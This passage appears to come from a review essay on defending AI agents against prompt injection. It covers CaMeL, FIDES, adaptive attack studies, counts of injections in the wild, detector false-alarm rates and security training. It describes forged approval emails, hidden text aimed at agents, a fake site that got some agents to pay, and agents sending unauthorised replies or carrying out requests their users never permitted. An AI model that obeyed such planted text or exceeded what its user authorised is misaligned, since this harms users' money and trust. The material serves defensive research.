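The loss seems to shrink as models improve. On a different set of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off all the policies, so the whole loss came from having to plan in advance. The planning model must write code to handle each tool's results before seeing any of them, and stronger models do this better.

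### Information-flow control and the Rule of Two

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES that uses the same technique. When FIDES combines data from several sources, it treats the result as untrusted if any source is untrusted, and as readable only by people who may read every source. One of its policies allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision to take it.

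FIDES, unlike CaMeL, lets the model revise its plan as results come in, but it hides untrusted text from the model. For instance, FIDES can have a second model read an email and answer only yes or no to whether it contains a meeting request. An attacker can hardly fit an instruction into that answer, so a designer might let the agent act on it. But with the approval email, the attacker only needs to cause a false "yes".

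With its policies on, FIDES carried out none of the AgentDojo injections that violated them, while an undefended agent carried out 152. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent: 59% versus 75% of office tasks, 41% versus 70% of travel tasks, 52.5% versus 98.8% of banking tasks, and 47.6% versus 93.3% of Slack tasks. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

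Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline that doesn't require tracking each value. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. An email assistant could follow the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by sending only to trusted recipients. The payments agent has all three, so the rule requires a person to approve its payments, whatever the value of *q*. If the firm let the agent read only authenticated approvals from trusted staff, it would no longer have the first property.

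OpenAI's guide, published in August 2026, similarly advises companies to prevent untrusted content from authorising consequential actions on its own. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task. In one of its examples, which involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal commits the firm to a contract, which was never part of the task. A limit on payments would not prevent this, so OpenAI recommends separate approval for new commitments.

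### What a user can confirm

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on a person for some of the hard cases. Users can usually say whether they wanted an action and whether they recognise the recipient, but they can't tell from a pop-up whether new bank details belong to a supplier. If the approver sees only the forged email, asking them adds no information, and the trade-off in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies to them too. A phone call to the manager would add information, and software that tracks labels could make the question more useful by showing that the account number came from the email and doesn't match the firm's records.

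People may also approve requests without checking them. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's warning about "user fatigue" and explains that people who are constantly asked for approval may start saying yes to everything. Even experts make mistakes, and Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Meta lists "a user blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

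The rate matters a great deal in the approval email example. If the user approves a share *m* of forgeries, asking is worth 8 − (10 + 190*m*)*q*. With the original loss of 190, asking is the best option in these ranges:

| Share of forgeries the user approves | Values of *q* at which asking is best |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05% to 80% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.1% to 41% |
| Half | 2.1% to 7.6% |
| 4 in 5 | None |

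If the user approves more than about 79% of forgeries, asking is never the best option, and the agent should pay when *q* is below 5% and decline otherwise. A developer can't work out the share of forgeries the user approves, *m*, from the overall approval rate. A user who approves 99% of requests may be careless, or may be checking carefully when 99% of the requests are genuine. The developer could tell the two apart by sending harmless test forgeries, much as companies test staff with fake phishing emails.

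When permissions settle routine cases, the agent asks the user fewer questions, so the user should be more likely to give each one attention. Attackers also get fewer chances to exploit these questions.

### When the agent must act on what it reads

The main objection to isolation is that it also blocks genuine approvals, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example. Much of an agent's work is acting on what other people write. Costa and colleagues saw this problem with FIDES, where many of the failures on banking tasks were by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. By their count, in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads, compared with only 5% of its office tasks.

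Tasks that let outside text determine the agent's actions, such as "do everything on my to-do list", are also among the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues compared them with requests that specify everything. Against an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini, the standard attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where outside text determined the action and 43.3% of cases where the request specified everything, though the first group had only 24 cases. Three systems that restrict actions kept attack success at or below 11% in both groups. Two of them often did so by permitting only tools that read data, which would also prevent the agent from completing many of the tasks that depend on outside text.

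Some restrictions reduce task completion much more than others. One of the three systems, Progent, limits which tools an agent may call. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it reduced completion from 46.7% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Another, ROPE, checks whether sensitive details such as a recipient can be traced back to the user. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of the tasks, and the rewritten attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. Independent tests would be useful, because some of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed ROPE, and it lowered completion from 36.7% to 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

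Defenders of restrictions can reply that isolation needn't treat all outside text alike. Costa and colleagues labelled every email body as untrusted because AgentDojo's attackers could write there, but they note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. A firm could go further and require managers to sign approvals cryptographically. The agent could then act on signed approvals and treat only unsigned ones with suspicion.

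If a firm receives 1,000 approvals, five of them forged, an agent that can't tell them apart faces a *q* of 0.5%. It does best to pay them all, for a total of 995 × 10 − 5 × 190 = 9,000, compared with 7,950 if it asks about every one. If managers have signed 900 of the genuine approvals, the forgeries must be among the other 100, where *q* is 5%. The agent then pays the signed ones and asks about the rest, for a total of 900 × 10 + 95 × 8 − 5 × 2 = 9,750. The signatures add 750 to the total, even though most of the unsigned approvals are genuine.

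A signature shows only that someone used the manager's key, not that the manager read the invoice or that nobody stole the key. Signatures are also of little use to an assistant that answers letters from strangers.

Making actions reversible helps where verification isn't possible. If the bank holds each payment for a day and someone compares it with the firm's records before release, the agent can act on an uncertain approval without risking the full 190. The delay is useless if nobody does the comparison. Holding actions for review also can't protect secrets that have already been disclosed, since OpenAI points out that a disclosure can't always be undone.

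### What is left for a decision rule

Some urgent, irreversible actions will still depend on unsigned approvals. For example, a supplier may refuse to release a delivery until the firm pays, while the manager who supposedly approved the payment is on a flight. If the agent has permission to pay, it needs either an estimate of *q* or a rule for acting without one. If the agent lacks permission, whoever handles the exception faces the same problem.

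Permissions also don't control what the agent tells its user. Meta notes that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's response. An agent with no access to payments can still read a forged email and tell the user that the manager has approved an invoice, which the user may then pay. The agent therefore has to decide how much confidence to express in what it has read, and when to say that it couldn't verify a claim.

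The designer must choose the limit *B*. If the daily limit rises from ten recoverable payments to twenty, the agent no longer has to ask about the extra ten, which gains the firm 20 on a normal day. On a day when all the approvals are forged, the firm loses 170 more than it would if the agent asked. The higher limit is worthwhile only if fewer than about 10.5% of days are like this. The designer has time to think and consult colleagues, unlike an agent with an urgent email, but the right limit still depends on how likely an attack is.

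## Can the probability of attack be known?

Permissions limit what a firm can lose to an attack, but the firm still needs some idea of how likely attacks are, both to set those limits and to decide the cases that permissions don't settle. If the attack rate is stable and measurable, the firm can use it to calculate expected utility and has little reason to be ambiguity-averse. But if the rate changes whenever the firm changes its defences, an old measurement may be badly wrong, and a set of probabilities describes the firm's knowledge better than a single figure.

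The probability of attack depends on how often attackers try and how often an attempt works, which researchers measure in different ways. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 approval emails, of which 200 are forged, and has a filter that never blocks a genuine one. If the filter stops 196 of the forgeries, the agent sees 4 forgeries among 9,804 emails. The probability of forgery, *q*, is then about 0.04%, and the agent should pay without asking. If attackers still send 200 forgeries but learn to get 180 of them past the filter, *q* rises to 1.8%, and the agent should ask.

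### How often an attempt succeeds

Until late 2025, developers mostly tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round a model's safety rules. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. Automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

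Two of the defences are meant to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time, so the low rates were mostly due to weak fixed attacks.

The 90% figure isn't a forecast either, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An attacker who gives up after ten tries might succeed far less often. The researchers also tested each defence on the benchmarks its developers had used, so the rates don't show which defence is best.

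*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that varied the attacker's strength and budget. It used 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for an ordinary task and the attacker controls part of the last tool result. The attacker wins if the agent then makes a particular tool call unrelated to the task. The attacker was a group of sixteen AI agents that worked in pairs and shared notes. Each agent could test 20 injections, for a maximum of 320 attempts per scenario.

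The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
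| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Someone who tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attacker would have concluded that it was immune to these attacks. Two other Flash models also failed to break it within 150 attempts in this comparison. In a separate set of runs, attackers from other model families, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, broke it in at most about 3% of scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 34% at the full budget.

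If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model that resists 87% of scenarios for 150 attempts should resist about 74% for 320. The actual figure was 66%, which suggests that the attackers improved as they went. Attackers also learned from one scenario to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of scenarios when Gemini 4 Argon attacked it without stored strategies, but only 5% when the attacker could save whatever worked and reuse it in later scenarios. A firm's risk therefore depends partly on what attackers have already learned from other firms.

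These conditions favoured the attacker. After each attempt, it received a score showing how close it had come, which a real attacker would rarely get. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and they chose mostly harmless goals, so a model's knowledge of security was less likely to make it refuse. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts, and an older, publicly available attack succeeded in 2.

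### Success per attempt and success per target

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep the agent's reply from revealing it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

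The results look much worse when counted by scenario. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A developer could accurately describe Claude Opus 4.5 as failing in 0.5% of attempts or in 35% of scenarios.

The success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with a successful attack can't be calculated from each other. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They did so in only 35%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, or have attracted much less effort. An average across scenarios could therefore be far from the risk a particular agent faces.

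The competition also gives some support to the view that success rates can be measured. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so a sample from early in the competition would have predicted the later rate fairly well. But that prediction covers only the same people attacking the same models under the same rules, and it doesn't cover copied attacks. When the researchers repeated attacks that had already succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, so a criminal who buys a working injection faces those odds rather than 0.5%.

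Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to find this out. The bound also applies only to the skills and methods participants used in the competition.

Where the attacker makes the attempts also matters. An attacker who has to send 150 emails to the firm's own agent before one works will probably set off an alarm. If the attacker practises on a copy of the agent instead, the firm's records will show a single email and none of the earlier attempts. A success rate is therefore useful to a firm only if it is reported with the attacker's strength, the number of attempts, and the feedback the attacker received.

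### How often attackers try

Measured rates of attack attempts in public places have been very low. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports and review code, and anybody with an account can write text that those agents read. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents.

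They found 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI agents, about 16 per million. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Others were instructions to stay away or to write reviews in a certain style. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or about one in 3.3 million items. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen items a day would encounter an attack roughly once every nine years.

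The web contains more injections, though most are not attempts to steal anything. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding cases from two other sources gave them 15,387 injections to classify. More than half were meant to disrupt visiting AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish. About a quarter were meant to stop AI companies from reusing the page's content, and a fifth to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and 157 to make an agent run a damaging command.

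Few of these attempts would work. The researchers gave 100 of the injections to 13 models asked to summarise the pages. Small models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of trials and commercial closed models in 0.6%. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments before the text reached the model stopped all 43 attacks.

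The evidence on whether these rates are stable is mixed. Khodayari and colleagues looked for their pages with injections in an archive from a year earlier. Of the pages they found there, 66% already contained an injection. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious injections on the public web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, they would triple in a year. On GitHub, the rate of hidden text addressed to agents more than doubled between June and September 2026, but the notes that projects leave for their own agents grew fivefold, so this is weak evidence that attacks rose.

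Google found little sophistication in the malicious examples and suspects that attackers had not yet used recent research on a large scale. It expects this to change, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work with AI. If this is right, today's rate is low partly because attackers have had little to gain, and it will rise as firms give agents access to more that is worth stealing.

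### What the counts leave out

A search for attacks makes two kinds of error, and researchers can correct only one of them well. The number of attacks in a collection is

(items the search flags) × (share of flagged items that are attacks) / (share of attacks that the search flags)

Researchers can find the second factor by reading the flagged items. Nakibly and Babo ran a keyword search on a month of GitHub data and found that 116 of 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. Google also found that most of its initial detections were harmless. Counting raw matches would therefore greatly exaggerate the threat.

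The denominator is much harder to find because it depends on attacks that nobody has noticed. The GitHub count covers only hidden text, so it misses a malicious but persuasive bug report written in plain view. The web study searched for known phrases, and Khodayari and colleagues note that it may miss disguised, unfamiliar or non-English injections. They add that a website can show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including research crawlers. Both web surveys leave out most social media, which usually requires a login.

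Even large errors of this kind might not change what an agent should do. If the GitHub search missed 99 of every 100 attacks, the true rate would still be only one in 33,000. The agent in the approval email example should start asking when the rate reaches 1.05%, which would mean the search found only one in about 35,000 attacks. For an agent that reads ordinary public text and faces similar payoffs, the rate is uncertain but almost certainly below the threshold, so ambiguity aversion would not change its decision.

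The larger problem is that few agents read a random sample of public text. More than half of the GitHub attacks targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort, review or test contributions. About one in five named the target's tools or outputs, so those attackers had studied the project first. The rate for a well-known project with a powerful agent must be higher than the average, but there are too few cases to say how much higher. The approval email belongs to a different population because it arrives in a private inbox that controls money, and none of these surveys covers private email.

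Attackers can also increase the number of agents that read a malicious page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, discovered by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers manipulated search results so that agents would be more likely to find their site. One site posed as software documentation and told agents to pay 3 dollars for a fake licence key. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent on this site, and four of them paid. Such a site would be only a few pages among billions in a survey of the web, but an agent looking for that software might find it immediately.

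Reports from security companies have the opposite bias, because they describe attacks that someone caught and thought worth publishing. Palo Alto Networks describes injections it found in its own monitoring data, including one meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. These cases show that attackers are trying, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without a count of everything the company examined.

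### Can an attacker change the agent's estimate?

An agent might estimate the probability that the email is forged, using the email and whatever else it can see. But if the email is forged, the attacker wrote it and may have worded it to distort that estimate.

Several studies in 2026 tested this kind of influence on typed decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and report a probability for each, without writing text. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested one such model, Jev, on 510 cases in which a tool result contained an injection. The injection raised the probability of the attacker's chosen action by 0.043 on average, but Jev selected that action in only 9 cases (1.8%). Adding an override phrase, which had strengthened the same attacks against ordinary language models, reduced that number to zero.

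The researchers then let an attacker see Jev's reported probabilities and revise each injection up to 24 times. The highest probability the attacker reached for each injection averaged 0.084, up from 0.043 for the original injections. In fresh tests, the number of successful attacks rose from 9 to 18, or 3.5% of cases. Most attacks therefore changed the probabilities without changing Jev's decision.

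The attack succeeded mostly where the decision had been close. In 13 cases, the safe options led the attacker's option by 0.1 or less, or trailed it, before the revisions began. The attack succeeded in all 13 of these cases and in 5 of the other 497. This pattern needs confirmation because 14 of the 18 successes involved the same attacker goal.

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher attack success rates with the same version of Jev. The tasks included detecting spam, routing customer requests and answering factual questions, and the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. At least one of eight injections succeeded in 49.6% of samples. Across six models, this figure ranged from 18% to 83%.

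Part of the difference comes from how the two studies count. Four of the eight injections went into the task's instructions, which someone who only sends an email can't change. When the attacker could add text only to the material Jev was judging, at least one of four injections succeeded in 41.9% of samples. The most effective single injection succeeded in 30.1%, still far above 1.8%. Getting a model to answer the same question differently may be easier than getting it to choose an unrelated tool, but neither study tested this directly.

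Attacks that appear to succeed also need checking. Lan and colleagues made small edits to texts, intending to leave the correct answer unchanged, and at least one edit changed Jev's answer in 69.7% of samples. The rate fell to 36.6% when they counted only edits after which two other models still gave the original answer. In many of the excluded cases, the edit may have changed the correct answer or made the question unclear, so Jev had not necessarily made a mistake.

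These experiments measured the probabilities of actions and answers, not of forgery, so the sizes of the shifts don't carry over directly to *q*. But in the approval email example, a small error can change the agent's decision. If the agent correctly estimates *q* at 3%, it asks, but an attacker who can lower that estimate by two percentage points gets paid. Jev also reports probabilities in steps of one percentage point, so it would report both 0.6% and 1.4% as 1%, although the agent should pay at 0.6% and ask at 1.4%.

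The agent also can't rely on low confidence to reveal that someone has misled it. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, found that typed models were no less confident in their decisions after an attack had reversed them than before the attack.

A designer can reduce this problem by basing the estimate on facts that the attacker can't write, such as whether the sender's address is authentic and whether the invoice matches an order. Such facts helped in Zscaler's second test, which used attackers' fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models classified the fake site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

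### Which parts can be estimated

A firm can measure how its own agent performs against a specified attacker. It can hire testers, give them a method, a budget and a copy of the agent, and record in how many scenarios their attacks succeed. This gives a reasonable estimate for that version of the agent against attackers of similar skill. The firm can also count the forgeries it has discovered and use authenticated records to identify approvals that are certainly genuine.

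Testing can't establish who will attack next, or with what. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 87% within the same number of attempts when only the attacking model was changed. A firm's test results can therefore go out of date when someone else releases a better model.

Often the firm needs only an upper bound on *q*. Suppose attackers try to forge up to 2% of approvals, as in the example of 200 in 10,000. The agent should ask only if more than about 52% of those forgeries get past the filter. If strong testers get at most 34% through, *q* is at most about 0.7%, so the agent should pay whether it maximises expected utility or follows maxmin.

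A maxmin agent and an expected utility maximiser can disagree if the firm can't narrow the range that far. Suppose one expert thinks 2% of forgeries will get through and another thinks 90% will. The maxmin agent plans for 90% and asks. An expected utility maximiser that trusts the experts equally expects 46% to get through, so it pays. If it gives the second expert 60% of the weight instead, it expects about 55% and asks. The test results can't show which weight is right if the experts disagree about attackers nobody has tested.

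Past data are least helpful for predicting how attackers would respond to a change of policy. As in the forgery game, a firm whose agent has always asked before paying has records only from a time when forging was unprofitable. For a month, the firm could let the agent pay small amounts without asking, but attackers might not notice in time, or might wait until the firm extended the policy to larger payments. The firm therefore needs either a model of what attackers want or a range of attack rates wide enough to allow for its ignorance.

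## What caution costs and what exploitation costs

Even a firm that knew the attack rate exactly would need to know how much it would lose from each kind of mistake before choosing a level of caution. The payoffs in the approval email example are only illustrative. Researchers now have good figures for how many ordinary tasks a defence disrupts, but far fewer for what attackers take.

### False alarms

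Many developers protect agents with a detector, a small model that reads each tool result before the agent does and removes anything that looks like an injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often fifteen detectors flag harmless results. Liu made the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present, so all 339 results were harmless. A task counted as blocked if a detector flagged any of its results. The table gives percentages for five of the detectors. The last column shows how many injections each one catches when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of harmless results.

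| Detector | Harmless results flagged, default setting | Harmless tasks blocked, default setting | Injections caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 |

PIGuard flags 30% of results but blocks 60% of tasks, because a typical task produces three or four results and one false alarm is enough to block the task. It even flagged a message confirming a password change.

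Replacing PIGuard with the Horizon-Labs detector would reduce both errors in this test. Liu attributes this to detectors working best on text in the same form as their training data. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on examples that resemble tool results. PIGuard's training data included complete emails and tables from another benchmark, and on that benchmark it catches 95.1% of injections at the same false-alarm rate. Liu also found that removing the field names from a related set of tool results cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7%, with little change in the share of injections it caught.

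The false-alarm figures are more dependable than the detection figures. Liu used only fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapted to a detector would get more injections past it but wouldn't change how often it flags harmless text. Detectors also ranked similarly for false alarms on a second agent benchmark, but their detection rates could change greatly. Prismor, for example, caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on the other benchmark. The harmless test material still has to be realistic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that false alarms on harmless prompts about security differ between prompts written for a test and those from public collections.

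Ma and colleagues directly measured how much defenses reduce benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking. On AgentDojo, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced it by a quarter to a half with all five models. DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions and uses a model to look for conflicting instructions, reduced it from 70.2% to 45.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points, although Progent did far worse on the more open-ended AgentDyn.

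CaMeL usually lost the most tasks and stopped the most attacks. Among the other defences, those that lost more tasks didn't reliably stop more attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases against PIGuard and 15.4% against ProtectAI, but only 7.7% against Progent.

### Emails that differ by one clause

Detectors look for text that resembles an instruction or a known attack, and a forged approval may resemble neither. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 4,200 pairs of work emails to a user whose AI assistant can send replies. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one version, the clause claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, for instance under a company policy, while in the neutral version it makes an ordinary request.

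They ran two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails and measured how often each gave a higher score to a randomly chosen authority-claiming email than to a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. Meta had trained them to find something else. They also saw only the email, while the right response depends on what the user has authorised. But a detector that screens payment approvals would face the same difficulty.

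Suppose the agent in the approval email example asks the user about emails that a detector flags and pays the rest. A detector that only guesses flags forged and genuine approvals equally often, so asking about a flagged email is better than paying only when *q* is above 1.05%, the same threshold as with no detector. If the detector flagged 82.2% of forgeries and 1% of genuine approvals, as Horizon-Labs does with AgentDojo's cruder injections, asking about flagged emails would be better once *q* passed about 0.013%.

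Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then tested SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections by preferring the user's task over instructions in outside text. The table shows how often each model sent a reply, as a percentage. If the user had asked only for a summary, any reply was unauthorised.

| User's request | Email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise only | Neutral | 49.8 | 85.1 |
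| Summarise only | Claims authority | 54.0 | 88.2 |
| Reply where appropriate | Neutral | 97.3 | 99.7 |
| Reply where appropriate | Claims authority | 97.7 | 99.8 |

The security training raised the rate of unauthorised replies by about 35 points on both kinds of email, so SecAlign seems to have become more likely to reply in general, not more easily fooled by claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed reactions to familiar attack patterns without teaching the model to judge what the user had authorised.

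In another test, both models had to summarize about 4,300 emails and warn about anything suspicious. The emails contained injections that people had written for a public challenge. Neither model obeyed the injections, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%. A model that ignores an injection without flagging it protects the user from that message but leaves them unaware of the attack.

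The adaptive attack that raised success from 0.67% to 96.7% targeted an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacking model knew the assistant's instructions and had three series of up to 15 emails for each scenario, but its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails, unchanged, also worked in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. In a variation, the attacker was supposed to argue only from the user's interests, without inventing an authorisation. This rarely worked on Claude but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2, though the attacker often broke the rule. These figures count unauthorised emails, many of which would do little harm, so they can't be converted into losses.

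Two further experiments, with no attacker, made agents safer and left them almost as useful. In 300 scenarios, a user let an assistant act on certain kinds of request from a colleague, who later asked for something the user hadn't permitted. With no earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of the unpermitted requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%, and the models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests.

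In the other experiment, a colleague's email requested both a permitted internal task and a message to an outsider that the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that messages to outsiders needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero. The agents still did the permitted work almost every time.

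### Losing usefulness without gaining security

The trade-off in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies only to cases that look identical to the agent. In other cases, a defence can reduce both errors or increase both. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. With Google's Gemma-4-12B on AgentDojo, spotlighting lowered benign utility from 84.5% to 80.4% and raised attack success from 39.5% to 43.9%.

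He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on fixed attacks. Its benign utility fell from 61.9% to 44.3%, but an adaptive search still succeeded against it in 20 of 40 cases, down from 23 before training.

Dhouib and colleagues explain how security training can make an agent less useful. The training examples teach the model to ignore instructions in tool results, but seldom teach it to follow legitimate ones. In their example, a user tells an agent to change a password without further help. The original model uses its tools to find the verification code and changes the password, while the trained model stops and asks the user for the code.

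In their own method, RAISED, the model first invents tasks that require it to follow instructions in tool results. It solves these tasks and then writes injections to place in the results. A copy of the model trains on versions with and without the injections. In both cases it has to match the original model's predictions for the clean version, so it learns to behave as if the injection weren't there.

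RETA, a method from He and colleagues, makes the model reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's task. It trains the model against an attacking model that is rewarded both for succeeding and for finding new kinds of injection. The table compares both methods with later versions of SecAlign, and all results are percentages. Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma with fixed attacks, and He and colleagues tested the other two models with six kinds of adaptive attack.

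| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B (fixed attacks) | None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 |
| | SecAlign | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| | RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (adaptive attacks) | None | 61.9 | 57.5 | 32.1 |
| | SecAlign | 64.9 | 69.2 | 12.5 |
| | RETA | 60.8 | 55.8 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (adaptive attacks) | None | 48.5 | 47.1 | 14.2 |
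| | SecAlign | 46.4 | 47.9 | 5.0 |
| | RETA | 45.4 | 49.2 | 3.8 |

RAISED stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemma while lowering benign utility by one point, and agents completed many more tasks under attack. That loss is small compared with adversarial training, which lowers image classifiers' accuracy by about 8 points. But nobody has shown that RAISED withstands adaptive attacks, and the history of other defences gives reason to doubt that it would.

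RETA did withstand the adaptive attacks, the most effective of which succeeded in only 3 of 40 cases against Qwen3-4B and 2 of 40 against Llama-3.1-8B. RETA lowered benign utility by one point on one model and three points on the other. In the table, only SecAlign on Qwen3-4B improved all three measures under adaptive attack, and its gain in benign utility was 3 of 97 tasks. These are small models, and 40 cases are too few to rule out a stronger attack.

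SecAlign helped in tests where the injection asked for something unrelated to the user's task, but did harm in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, where the agent had to judge what the user had permitted. RETA also has trouble with permission. He et al. found that it sometimes treats information from a tool as unusable even when the user's task requires it. In other failures, the model correctly describes an injection as untrustworthy and then carries it out.

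The effect of a defence can also depend on the type of task. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B on its own failures raised its benign utility on banking tasks from 25% to 44% and cut attack success from 27% to 6%. On Slack tasks, the same training stopped every attack but lowered benign utility from 52% to 33%. AgentDojo has only 16 banking tasks and 21 Slack tasks, so a few tasks account for these changes. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that strengthening the agent's instructions was the most effective single defence, but its effect on usefulness varied by model.

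### Needless refusals

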